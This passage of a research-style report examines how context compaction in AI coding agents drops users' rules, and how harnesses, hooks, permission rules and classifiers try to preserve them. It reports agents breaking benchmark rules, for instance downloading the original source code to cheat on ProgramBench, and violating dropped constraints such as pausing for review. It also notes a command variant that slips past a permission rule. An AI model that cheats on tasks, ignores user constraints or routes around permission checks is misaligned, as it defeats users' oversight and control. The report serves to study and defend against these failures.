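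SelfCompact did better than compaction at fixed intervals in 11 of 12 mathematics settings while using a similar number of tokens. On web research, it scored 5 to 9 points higher than agents without compaction and cost 30 to 70 per cent less. *AutoCompact* (2026) instead trains a coding agent to decide when to compact, what to keep and how to continue.

| Design | What happens to a rule in a user message | What the tests measured |
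|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Triage | Stays word for word if the classifier recognises it | Rules kept and task success |
| Min and Chen's source check | Stays if the harness keeps the message; a restatement in the summary may be deleted | Task success |
| Slipstream | Depends on the summary and the judge | Task success |
| Structured eviction | Stays word for word | Task success |
| SelfCompact | Stays word for word in the opening request; otherwise depends on the summary | Correct answers |

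The end of a sub-task is a sensible time for an agent to compact its context when it is solving a mathematics problem, but it could be a bad time when the agent has been told to wait. If a user asks an agent to suggest deletions and then wait, the agent finishes its sub-task when the list is complete, which is when the instruction to wait starts to matter. If the user added that instruction after the opening request, compaction could remove it just before the agent decides whether to delete anything.

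## What long coding runs lose, October 2026

Most tests of those designs scored only whether the agent finished its task. Salle and colleagues measured both task scores and lost rules on the same kind of long run. For two of the three models that compacted often enough to judge, task scores hardly changed however often the harness compacted the history. The third, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored clearly lower on one of the three benchmarks when compaction was frequent. But the summaries left out many of the rules the agents had been given.

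### Task scores under five strategies

The experiments all used the OpenCode harness and varied the compaction. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Besides ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, they worked on PaperBench, in which an agent must write code to reproduce a machine-learning paper without seeing the original code.

The baseline was an ordinary summary by the model doing the work. The other four strategies changed one thing each:

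- The harness also clears old tool output.
- It saves the full history to a file and gives the location in the summary.
- It deletes the model's older reasoning before the summary.
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

None of the four beat the baseline by more than the margin of error on any benchmark, and some did worse. With GPT-5.4 on PaperBench, deleting the reasoning and using Haiku's summaries each lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.43. Haiku's summaries also lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to 0.18, but made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6. A cheap compactor that works well with one model may therefore work badly with another.

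Salle and colleagues also varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which all have million-token context windows, scored about the same at every threshold. But Gemini averaged at most one compaction per run, so its steady scores are little evidence about the effect of compaction. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has the smallest window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

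These comparisons can only detect large effects. Each setting had two runs per task, the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support any conclusion, and the scores exclude runs that produced no valid submission.

### Rules missing from the summaries

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build whole programs without any source code to start from. Salle and colleagues gave agents six hours per task. The prompt forbids them to copy the original program's source or binary into their work, use the internet, or submit anything derived from the original or wrapped around it.

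The rules are in the first user message, so under OpenCode they last only if each summary restates them. OpenCode's prompt asks for constraints to be included. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check every summary for each rule. Of the three rules, an average of 0.92 were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

| Model that wrote the summary | Rules missing, of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three | Share of rules kept |
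|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% | 83% |

The last column follows from the first. For example, GPT-5.4 kept $1 - 1.76/3 \approx 0.41$ of the rules.

Salle and colleagues attribute the rising average to compounding loss, because each summary is written from the one before and nothing restores a missing rule. That is plausible, but the average also mixes models that compact at very different rates. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5 times, so the figures from the tenth compaction on come mostly from the GPT models. Those models were already missing more than one rule on average after their first compaction. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 therefore comes from a change in which models are counted.

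One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two closely agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85 for the copying rule, 0.96 for the internet rule and 0.80 for the originality rule. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge had marked a rule as kept and the researcher had marked it as missing, so the true losses are probably slightly higher than the reported ones.

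### Whether lost rules led to cheating

Many agents broke the rules, for instance by downloading the original source code and building that. Salle and colleagues don't attribute this to the summaries, mainly because, they say, the cheating began before the first compaction. But their detailed counts show that this is true of only one model.

| Model | Runs that broke a rule | Before the first compaction | After a summary that kept the rule | After a summary that dropped it | Unclear |
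|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 typically cheated within the first 30 or so steps of a run of about 1,400, when its context still contained the rules word for word, so compaction can't explain that cheating. The GPT models mostly cheated after a summary that left out the rule, but their summaries left out most rules at almost every compaction, so nearly anything they did late in a run would have followed such a summary.

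To separate the two, Salle and colleagues looked at what happened after each compaction in the 60 runs that had been clean until then. They counted each rule separately, which gave 4,980 cases. Agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 23 of the 3,940 cases (0.6 per cent) where the summary had dropped it, and in 3 of the 1,040 (0.3 per cent) where the summary had kept it. A difference that size would arise by chance about a third of the time.

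All 26 breaches were of the internet rule. Agents broke it after 1.8 per cent of the summaries that lacked it and 0.9 per cent of those that included it. Over 28 compactions, if each were independent, those rates would give

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{28} \approx 0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - (1 - 0.009)^{28} \approx 0.2.$$

So if the difference is real, it would matter a great deal over a long run, even though it looks tiny per compaction. One side of the experiment had only three breaches, which is too few to tell whether the difference is real.

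The cheating could also cause the omission, since an agent that is already copying the original program may have little incentive to write "do not copy the original" in its notes. Salle and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. Their figures suggest that it isn't the main cause. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the early cheating, and its summaries kept the most rules. The GPT models had almost never cheated before their first compaction, yet their first summaries lacked more than one rule on average.

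This doesn't contradict Chen's finding that a rule missing from the summary leads to violations. In Chen's runs a user always asked for the forbidden action, but in ProgramBench nobody asks the agent to go online. The missing rule therefore matters only if the agent thinks of going online on its own, which makes the effect rarer and harder to measure.

### Constraints from real users

ProgramBench uses the same three rules in every run. To cover a wider range of rules, Salle and colleagues used sessions from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers working on public code repositories. About 69 per cent of the sessions are with Claude Code. The developers had installed a tool that records their sessions, so they are early adopters and not a cross-section of users.

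Salle and colleagues sampled 44 sessions that included a compaction. A model extracted every constraint that the user had stated and that still applied when the harness compacted the history, 269 in total. Another call to the model judged whether the next summary preserved each one. The summaries kept 81 per cent.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under this condition | 6.2% |
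| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |
| All constraints | | 19% |

Summaries lost process instructions, which cover how to work and what to leave alone, roughly six times as often as feature requirements, which describe what to build. The gap is too wide to be chance. Based on 39 process instructions and 96 feature requirements, the true loss rate is roughly 23 to 52 per cent for process instructions and 3 to 13 per cent for feature requirements. These ranges are a little too narrow, because several constraints can come from the same session.

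An instruction to wait for approval, like Yue's, is similar to the table's example of a process instruction. Based on these figures, a real Claude Code summary would drop such an instruction about one time in three.

The paper reports no human labels for these verdicts. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same verdict as the first on 88.8 per cent of the constraints. It was stricter, with an overall loss of 24.5 per cent. Its verdicts also showed feature requirements being lost least often and the other two kinds being lost at rates well above the average.

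Some of the gap may come from the judge's instructions to count a constraint as preserved if the summary "clearly implies" it. A summary that describes a finished warning message implies the requirement to build one, but nothing in a progress report implies that the agent should pause before the next phase. This doesn't make the finding wrong, since an agent reading the summary would also have trouble inferring the instruction to pause.

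The agents' later behaviour again suggested, but did not prove, that dropping constraints causes harm. The agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again, compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept. The gap was widest for process instructions, where they violated 4 of 7 dropped constraints and 3 of 19 kept ones. Half of the dropped constraints never came up again in the session.

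### Why the scores stay up

Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to what the agent can recover from disk. In their benchmarks, which they call "compaction-friendly", the goal is fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent can reopen its files after a compaction to see what it has built. The rules aren't in any file, so the agent can't recover one that the summary drops.

*CompAct-Bench* independently tests the part about files. The researchers stopped successful runs a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let a fixed agent continue from there. On coding tasks, they also had the agent continue with no history or summary. For tasks stopped at the three-quarter point, it finished 72 per cent when it started from the partly edited code and 16 per cent when it started from the original code, so the edits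 already in the files accounted for 56 percentage points.

Web research leaves no such record, because the agent's findings exist only in its context. Later compaction did more harm on these tasks. Average success fell from 53 per cent when compaction came at the first stopping point to 35 per cent at the last, while on coding it rose from 64 to 86 per cent.

But information on disk helps an agent only if the agent reads it. *CliffCompaction* (2026) counted how often coding agents reopened files after different kinds of compaction. Methods that only deleted old tool output led to 3.8 to 5.0 extra re-reads per task, compared with 2.4 for summaries. Agents working from summaries also opened fewer new files than agents with the full history. The suggested explanation is that agents accept a plausible paraphrase but return to the source when they can see that something is missing.

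The strategy that saved the full history to a file kept the three ProgramBench rules on disk, word for word. It did not raise task scores, and Salle and colleagues don't report whether agents used the file to look up rules.

The recovery argument explains why scores survive compaction, but not why summaries drop rules. A compactor that left out whatever the agent could recover would drop the feature requirements and keep the prohibitions, and the SWE-chat sessions show the opposite. The paper relies on the task-continuity hypothesis to explain why summaries drop rules.

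A benchmark can reveal the loss by counting a rule violation as a failure. Salle and colleagues rescored their ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however many compactions a run had, but the rescored results fell steadily, from 0.03 below the average with no compaction to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. Runs with many compactions are also longer and give the agent more time to cheat, so the decline can't be attributed to compaction alone.

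### Why one study finds 17 per cent and another 81

Wang and colleagues report that compactors kept 17 per cent of users' rules on average, while Salle and colleagues report 81 per cent for real sessions. Both measurements are sound, and they differ mostly because the studies measured different compactors.

The 17 per cent is the plain average of 24 results, from eight compactor settings on three kinds of history. Two settings use no summary and kept almost nothing. The six results for GPT-5.4-mini average 50 per cent, and the other 18 average 6 per cent. The overall average therefore mainly reflects small open models and crude methods, which few people would choose for a coding agent today.

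ProgramBench supports this reading. With the harness, prompt and rules held constant, retention ranged from 9 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex to 83 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Changing the model alone produced a difference as large as the one between the two studies.

| Source of the figure | Compactor | What it had to keep | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, planted rules | Mostly small open models | One rule in 100,000 tokens or more | 17% on average |
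| Wang and colleagues, GitHub issues | Small open models and two non-summary methods | One real constraint in about 104,000 tokens | At most 28.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safety rules in a file cut to half its length | 53%, then 10% after five rounds |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Three frontier models | Three rules, over a whole run | 9%, 41% and 83% |
| Salle and colleagues, SWE-chat | The models behind Claude Code | All of a user's active constraints, at one compaction | 81% |

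The kind of constraint accounts for a smaller part of the difference. Wang and colleagues studied only instructions that are separate from the main task, which rules out most feature requirements. Without that category, the SWE-chat sessions would have a retention rate of about 74 per cent. Even the two worst categories had a rate of about 63 per cent. Whether the constraints were real or planted doesn't explain most of the difference either, because the constraints from GitHub issues were real and the small models still lost most of them.

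The length of the compressed text also affects how many safety rules survive. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the token-level compressor LLMLingua-2 kept 55 per cent of safety rules when it halved a file and 2 per cent when it cut the file to a tenth. Wang and colleagues allowed the same tool 500 tokens for a history of 100,000, and it kept none. Salle and colleagues don't give the length of the Claude Code summaries, so we cannot tell how much of their better result comes from extra length.

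Users' behaviour probably also helps agents retain rules. Baumann and colleagues found that developers corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. Someone who keeps correcting an agent repeats the rules, often late in the history, whereas a planted rule appears only once. Wang and colleagues showed that repetition and late placement both improve retention.

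Prompts have a less consistent effect. The pi-mono prompt did better than Anthropic's on some histories and worse on others. OpenCode's prompt asks for constraints, but GPT-5.3-Codex still dropped most of the rules.

Finally, the judges applied different standards. The ProgramBench judge had to mark a rule as missing unless the summary stated it explicitly, while the SWE-chat judge also accepted rules that were only implied. A stricter judge would have lowered the 81 per cent figure, as the second judge did by about five points.

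### Better models and larger windows

The gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that better models could solve much of the problem. Salle and colleagues consider two reasons why some models cope better with compaction, but can't tell them apart. Newer models may write better summaries, or models built for million-token windows may have had more training on continuing from a summary. Window size alone doesn't explain rule loss, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both have million-token windows, yet GPT-5.4's summaries lacked more than three times as many rules as Claude Opus 4.6's.

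Developers now train models to compact. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that jointly trains a model to do the task and write the summary. With it, the open model GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 6.6 percentage points more than the version without this training, using the same kind of compaction. The developers of GLM-5.2 also used the method. But the reported gains are in finished coding tasks. Such training would teach a model to preserve a user's prohibition only if breaking it reduced the model's reward, and coding tests rarely check for such violations.

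Newer compactors have mixed results even on finishing tasks. In *CompAct-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 led with 68.5 per cent, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash with 65.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.5. GLM-5.2 came ninth of twelve with 52 per cent, though a different model continued from its summaries, a setup it wasn't trained for. The benchmark always gives the agent the original task instructions again after compaction, so it can't show whether these models keep rules better than their predecessors. No study has yet measured that for the flagship models of autumn 2026.

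A larger window makes compaction rarer. Compaction was already rare at the 380,000-token threshold, and Salle and colleagues didn't test higher thresholds because the runs would seldom have reached them. An agent with a million-token window and a 90 per cent threshold would finish most of these jobs with its original instructions intact. The larger window is therefore a remedy for work of this length, but its drawback is that the rule ends up followed by several hundred thousand tokens of other material.

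For longer jobs, compacting later only postpones the loss of rules, and the summary may be worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, compacting longer histories lost more rules, so one compaction at 900,000 tokens could lose more than one at 160,000. But those tests stopped at 220,000 tokens, and Salle and colleagues don't break down rule loss by threshold, so it is still unknown whether a few large compactions are safer than many small ones.

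## How agent products carry rules across a compaction in late 2026

No context window is large enough for every job, so whether a rule survives depends largely on what the harness restores after a compaction. The products described here mostly restore files, system messages and settings, and rely on the summary to preserve what the user typed. In June 2026, Anthropic told users that if an instruction disappears after a compaction, they either gave it only in conversation or kept it in a subfolder's CLAUDE.md that hasn't reloaded yet. It advises moving instructions from the chat into CLAUDE.md.

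### What each product puts back

The table's information on OpenClaw and OpenCode comes from a guide VelvetShark wrote after the February incident and from Salle and colleagues, all of whom used or tested the software. The information in the other rows comes from the products' makers.

| Product | Date | Put back in full | Left to the summary | What the user or developer can set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
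| Claude Code | May to November 2026 | System prompt, main CLAUDE.md, start of the agent's saved notes, skills in use (up to a limit) | Everything typed in chat, and rules from subfolders | Focus of the summary, threshold, hooks, permission rules |
| Claude API | May to November 2026 | The latest turns, if the developer requests it | Older turns | Summary prompt, timing, text added afterwards |
| OpenAI API | November 2026 | Added tools and changed settings | Most of the conversation, in an encrypted item | Threshold and timing |
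| OpenClaw | After February 2026 | Files such as AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md, and about the last 20,000 tokens | Older chat | Rule files, approval list for commands |
| OpenCode | October 2026 | System message | The user's messages, including the first | Threshold, model that writes the summary |

Microsoft Agent Framework and LangMem are toolkits for developers who build their own agents. Chen noted in June 2026 that Microsoft's framework keeps system messages, so a developer can protect a rule by putting it in one. Chen's test showed that LangMem's summary component gives little protection to a rule in the history.

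Even Claude Code may reload only part of a file that contains rules. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's own notes, whichever comes first. A skill is a file of instructions for a particular kind of job that the agent loads when needed. After a compaction, Claude Code restores the skills the agent has used, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total. To stay within these limits, it cuts off the ends of long skills and drops the oldest skills first, so a prohibition at the bottom of a long skill file can disappear at the first compaction.

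Claude Code also re-reads up to five files, and by November 2026 Anthropic said it chose the most recently modified ones. This does little to preserve a rule from a company policy that the agent opened once and nobody has modified recently. If a file exceeds 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only a reference to its location.

According to Anthropic's June page, Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md, the rule file that many other agents use, but by November it could load AGENTS.md in place of CLAUDE.md. The `/context` command shows users which rule files are loaded in their session.

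OpenAI's November 2026 developer guide describes a different approach, in which OpenAI's server replaces the history with an encrypted item once it passes a threshold (200,000 tokens in the guide's example). The item is "not intended to be human-interpretable", so developers can't search it for a rule and can only test how the model behaves afterwards. The poor record of GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries in ProgramBench may not apply here, because those were ordinary summaries in OpenCode.

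OpenAI's automatic compaction keeps any tools that the developer added mid-conversation, even after repeated compactions. It also restores the latest settings for reasoning effort and output format. An output format set as a parameter is therefore kept exactly, while a typed instruction such as "reply only in bullet points" has to be carried in the encrypted item, which holds "key prior state and reasoning". The guide covers OpenAI's programming interface, so it doesn't establish what the Codex application does with rule files.

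### One rule in the chat and in a file

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code "don't push until I review". Pushing uploads code changes to a shared repository. Claude Code is in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan as of late November 2026.

At first, both models can read the rule. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the classifier treats such a rule as a reason to block matching actions, even those it would normally allow. The rule holds until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent judges that its condition has been met. That would guard against the kind of invented approval seen in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment.

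When the history fills up, the harness compacts it. In a short sample session from Anthropic, about 14,400 tokens of conversation become a summary of about 1,700. The summary keeps the user's requests and intent, technical concepts, files, errors, pending tasks and current work. The rule could go under "requests and intent", but no category is specifically for restrictions. In the real sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries dropped about a third of such instructions.

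If this summary drops the rule, the agent can no longer read it. The classifier rereads the user's boundaries from the conversation at each check instead of storing them, and Anthropic warns that it can lose a boundary when compaction removes the message that stated it. Pushing to the user's own repository is allowed by default, so without the rule neither model has an instruction to block the push. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which makes it less likely to ask before pushing.

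By default, the classifier would still block many other harmful actions, including production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. These are close to Chen's hard norms. "Don't push until I review" is a soft rule, and both safeguards can fail at once for soft rules.

If the developer had put the same sentence in the project's main CLAUDE.md file, Claude Code would reload it after compacting. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, so both models would have the rule again. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends permission settings for anyone who needs a firmer boundary. An ask rule makes the harness request approval before an action, and a deny rule blocks the action.

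| Where the developer puts the rule | After compaction | When the agent tries to push |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Both models may have lost it | The push may go ahead |
| Main CLAUDE.md | Both models can read it again | The classifier should block it, though with no guarantee |
| Ask rule in the settings | Unchanged | The harness asks the user |
| Deny rule in the settings | Unchanged | The harness blocks it |

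CLAUDE.md is a poor fit for a temporary rule, such as one against pushing before a review, because it loads in every session and a team usually shares it. Anthropic offers a personal file, CLAUDE.local.md, but the developer still has to delete the rule once the review is done. If the developer instead types "looks good, go ahead and push", that permission exists only in the chat, and the next compaction may drop it while the rule reloads from disk. This is safer than losing the rule, but the agent could then refuse to do what the developer has already approved.

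### Custom instructions, hooks and saved notes

Claude Code users can guide the summary by adding instructions to the `/compact` command. Anthropic's example is "focus on the auth bug fix", but a user could also write "keep every rule I have given you". This only helps if they run the command before automatic compaction, and they may not notice in time, especially if the agent is working alone.

Developers who use the Claude API can change the prompt for every compaction. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* listed a default starting point of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. A developer's prompt replaces the default entirely. Anthropic's sample prompt requests code snippets, variable names and technical decisions, so a developer who copied it would no longer request the current state and next steps, as the default does, and would still not request rules. To use the two sentences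 that Wang and colleagues tested, a developer would need to copy the whole default prompt and add them. Even then, the summaries would probably drop many rules.

Bypassing the summary is more dependable. Anthropic's API can pause after writing the summary so that the developer's code can insert messages before the agent continues. Developers can use this to build the pinning that Chen tested. They can also keep the last few turns word for word, but this protects only rules stated in those turns.

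Claude Code users can get a similar result with hooks. In its November 2026 guide, Anthropic describes a hook that runs after every compaction and adds its output to the agent's context. A user could have the hook print "Never push without my approval", and that rule would return to the context after each compaction. The user has to write the hook, so it works for a rule known in advance but not for one that comes up in conversation.

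A user could close that gap with two hooks. Claude Code can also run a hook on each message the user sends, and the hook receives the text. One hook could save any message that looks like a standing rule to a file, and another could print that file after each compaction. This would be a home-made version of Wang and colleagues' extractor, with the same risk of false rules.

Other hooks run before compaction. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization*, a blog post available by December 2025, describes one that saves a copy of the transcript because "some details get lost". The copy helps the user find out what is missing.

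Some harnesses have the model take notes before compaction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes this feature in Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. When the model has a memory tool, Inspect warns it to save important content before compaction, by default when the context window is 90 per cent full. This approach has the same weaknesses as OpenClaw's memory flush.

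Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a test of how many of a user's rules its own compaction keeps. Anthropic warns that compaction can lose a boundary, but doesn't say how often this happens. The best evidence for Claude Code is therefore Salle and colleagues' sample of real sessions.

### Where reloading files falls short

Rules in subfolders are the easiest to fix. They come back only when the agent works with a matching file, but the delay is usually harmless, because a rule about the payments folder matters most when the agent opens something there. The delay can do harm when the agent could break the rule without opening any file in the folder, as with "don't run the payments migration". The fix is to put such rules in the main file. To check whether a file has loaded, a user can set up a hook that logs which instruction files load and when.

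Subagents can lose a rule without any compaction. A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts for part of a job, with its own empty context window. In Anthropic's sample session, a subagent researching how the program handles session timeouts receives the main CLAUDE.md and a task description of about 120 tokens that the main agent writes. It doesn't receive the conversation or the main agent's saved notes.

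A rule given only in chat therefore reaches the subagent only if the main agent includes it in the task description. The rule can be lost there just as it can in a summary, and a task description has even less room. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents also skip CLAUDE.md to save space, so putting a rule in that file doesn't guarantee that it reaches them. The user would have to ask the main agent to pass the rule on, or enforce it in software.

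A model can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic says there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially when instructions are vague or conflict. If two rules conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file because longer files reduce adherence, which fits the research on long lists of rules. In the code conversion described earlier, the agent wrote the user's convention into CLAUDE.md and then broke it.

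### Limits that don't depend on the model reading a rule

Permission settings avoid these problems because the harness enforces them. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the model's context. If the rule names only certain commands, the tool stays available and the harness blocks the matching calls. Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips ordinary permission prompts.

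These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same command written differently. Anthropic pointed out in October 2026 that an ask rule for commands that begin with `git push` doesn't catch `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing in another folder. A hook that runs before each tool call can inspect the whole command, but if the hook's program crashes, the action normally goes ahead unless the user has set the hook to block on failure. A user who relies on a hook should test it by asking the agent to do the forbidden action.

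Developers can also make some actions reversible. A mail agent could have a tool that moves messages to the trash and no tool that empties it. If a summary then drops "don't delete anything until I confirm", the agent can still trash messages, but the user has time to restore them. Other actions can't be undone, such as emailing an outsider or publishing a password, so those need a block or a confirmation prompt beforehand.

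How well software can enforce a rule depends on whether a single action shows that the rule is about to be broken.

| Rule | How software could enforce it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Don't push until I review | Approval prompt before every push | The user approves without looking |
| Don't touch this file | A hook that blocks edits to it | The agent changes it through a shell command that the hook doesn't cover |
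| Don't spend more than 100 dollars | A check on the amount of each purchase | Several smaller purchases add up to more |
| Pause for review between phases | Plan mode, which blocks edits until the user approves a plan | No tool call marks the end of a later phase |
| Don't reveal anything confidential about the client | A second model that judges each message | The second model misjudges one |

Software can only partly enforce the rule about phases. Plan mode covers the first phase, but after that the harness receives a stream of edits and can't detect where the user would separate one phase from the next.

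For the last rule, Claude Code has hooks that pass each action to a Claude model along with a written instruction from the user. The model answers yes or no, and a "no" before a tool call stops the call. The instruction is in a settings file, so compaction doesn't affect it, and the model judges one action instead of a long history. It can still make mistakes. It may also miss permission the user has since given, because that message is in the conversation and not in the action it is judging.

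### What approval prompts cost the user

An approval prompt works only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

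Human reviewers added little to the classifier, catching 6 of the 116 commands it let through. Their refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The summaries that drop rules occur in long sessions, so the user may have clicked "approve" dozens of times before a lost rule makes a prompt important.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people probably do somewhat better with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets its agents run longer without interruption. The classifier's block rate stayed the same in long sessions, but the commands tested were dangerous in themselves, so the study doesn't show whether the classifier would still block a push after compaction had removed the user's request to wait.

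Users also avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A harness that asks for permission at every step can therefore lead users to turn the checks off.

Unattended runs have a different problem because nobody is there to approve actions. When a developer starts Claude Code from a script without choosing a mode, recent versions deny any action that needs approval unless a rule or a program has already allowed it. This is safe, but a job that depends on a denied action can't finish.

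Approval prompts seem more useful when they are rare and cover a larger decision. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were presumably about taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people read a plan more carefully than a command. An agent sorting an inbox should therefore list all its proposed deletions in one prompt and let the mail software enforce the wait for approval. Asking about each of 300 messages separately would give the user more chances to refuse, but the user would probably read each request less carefully.
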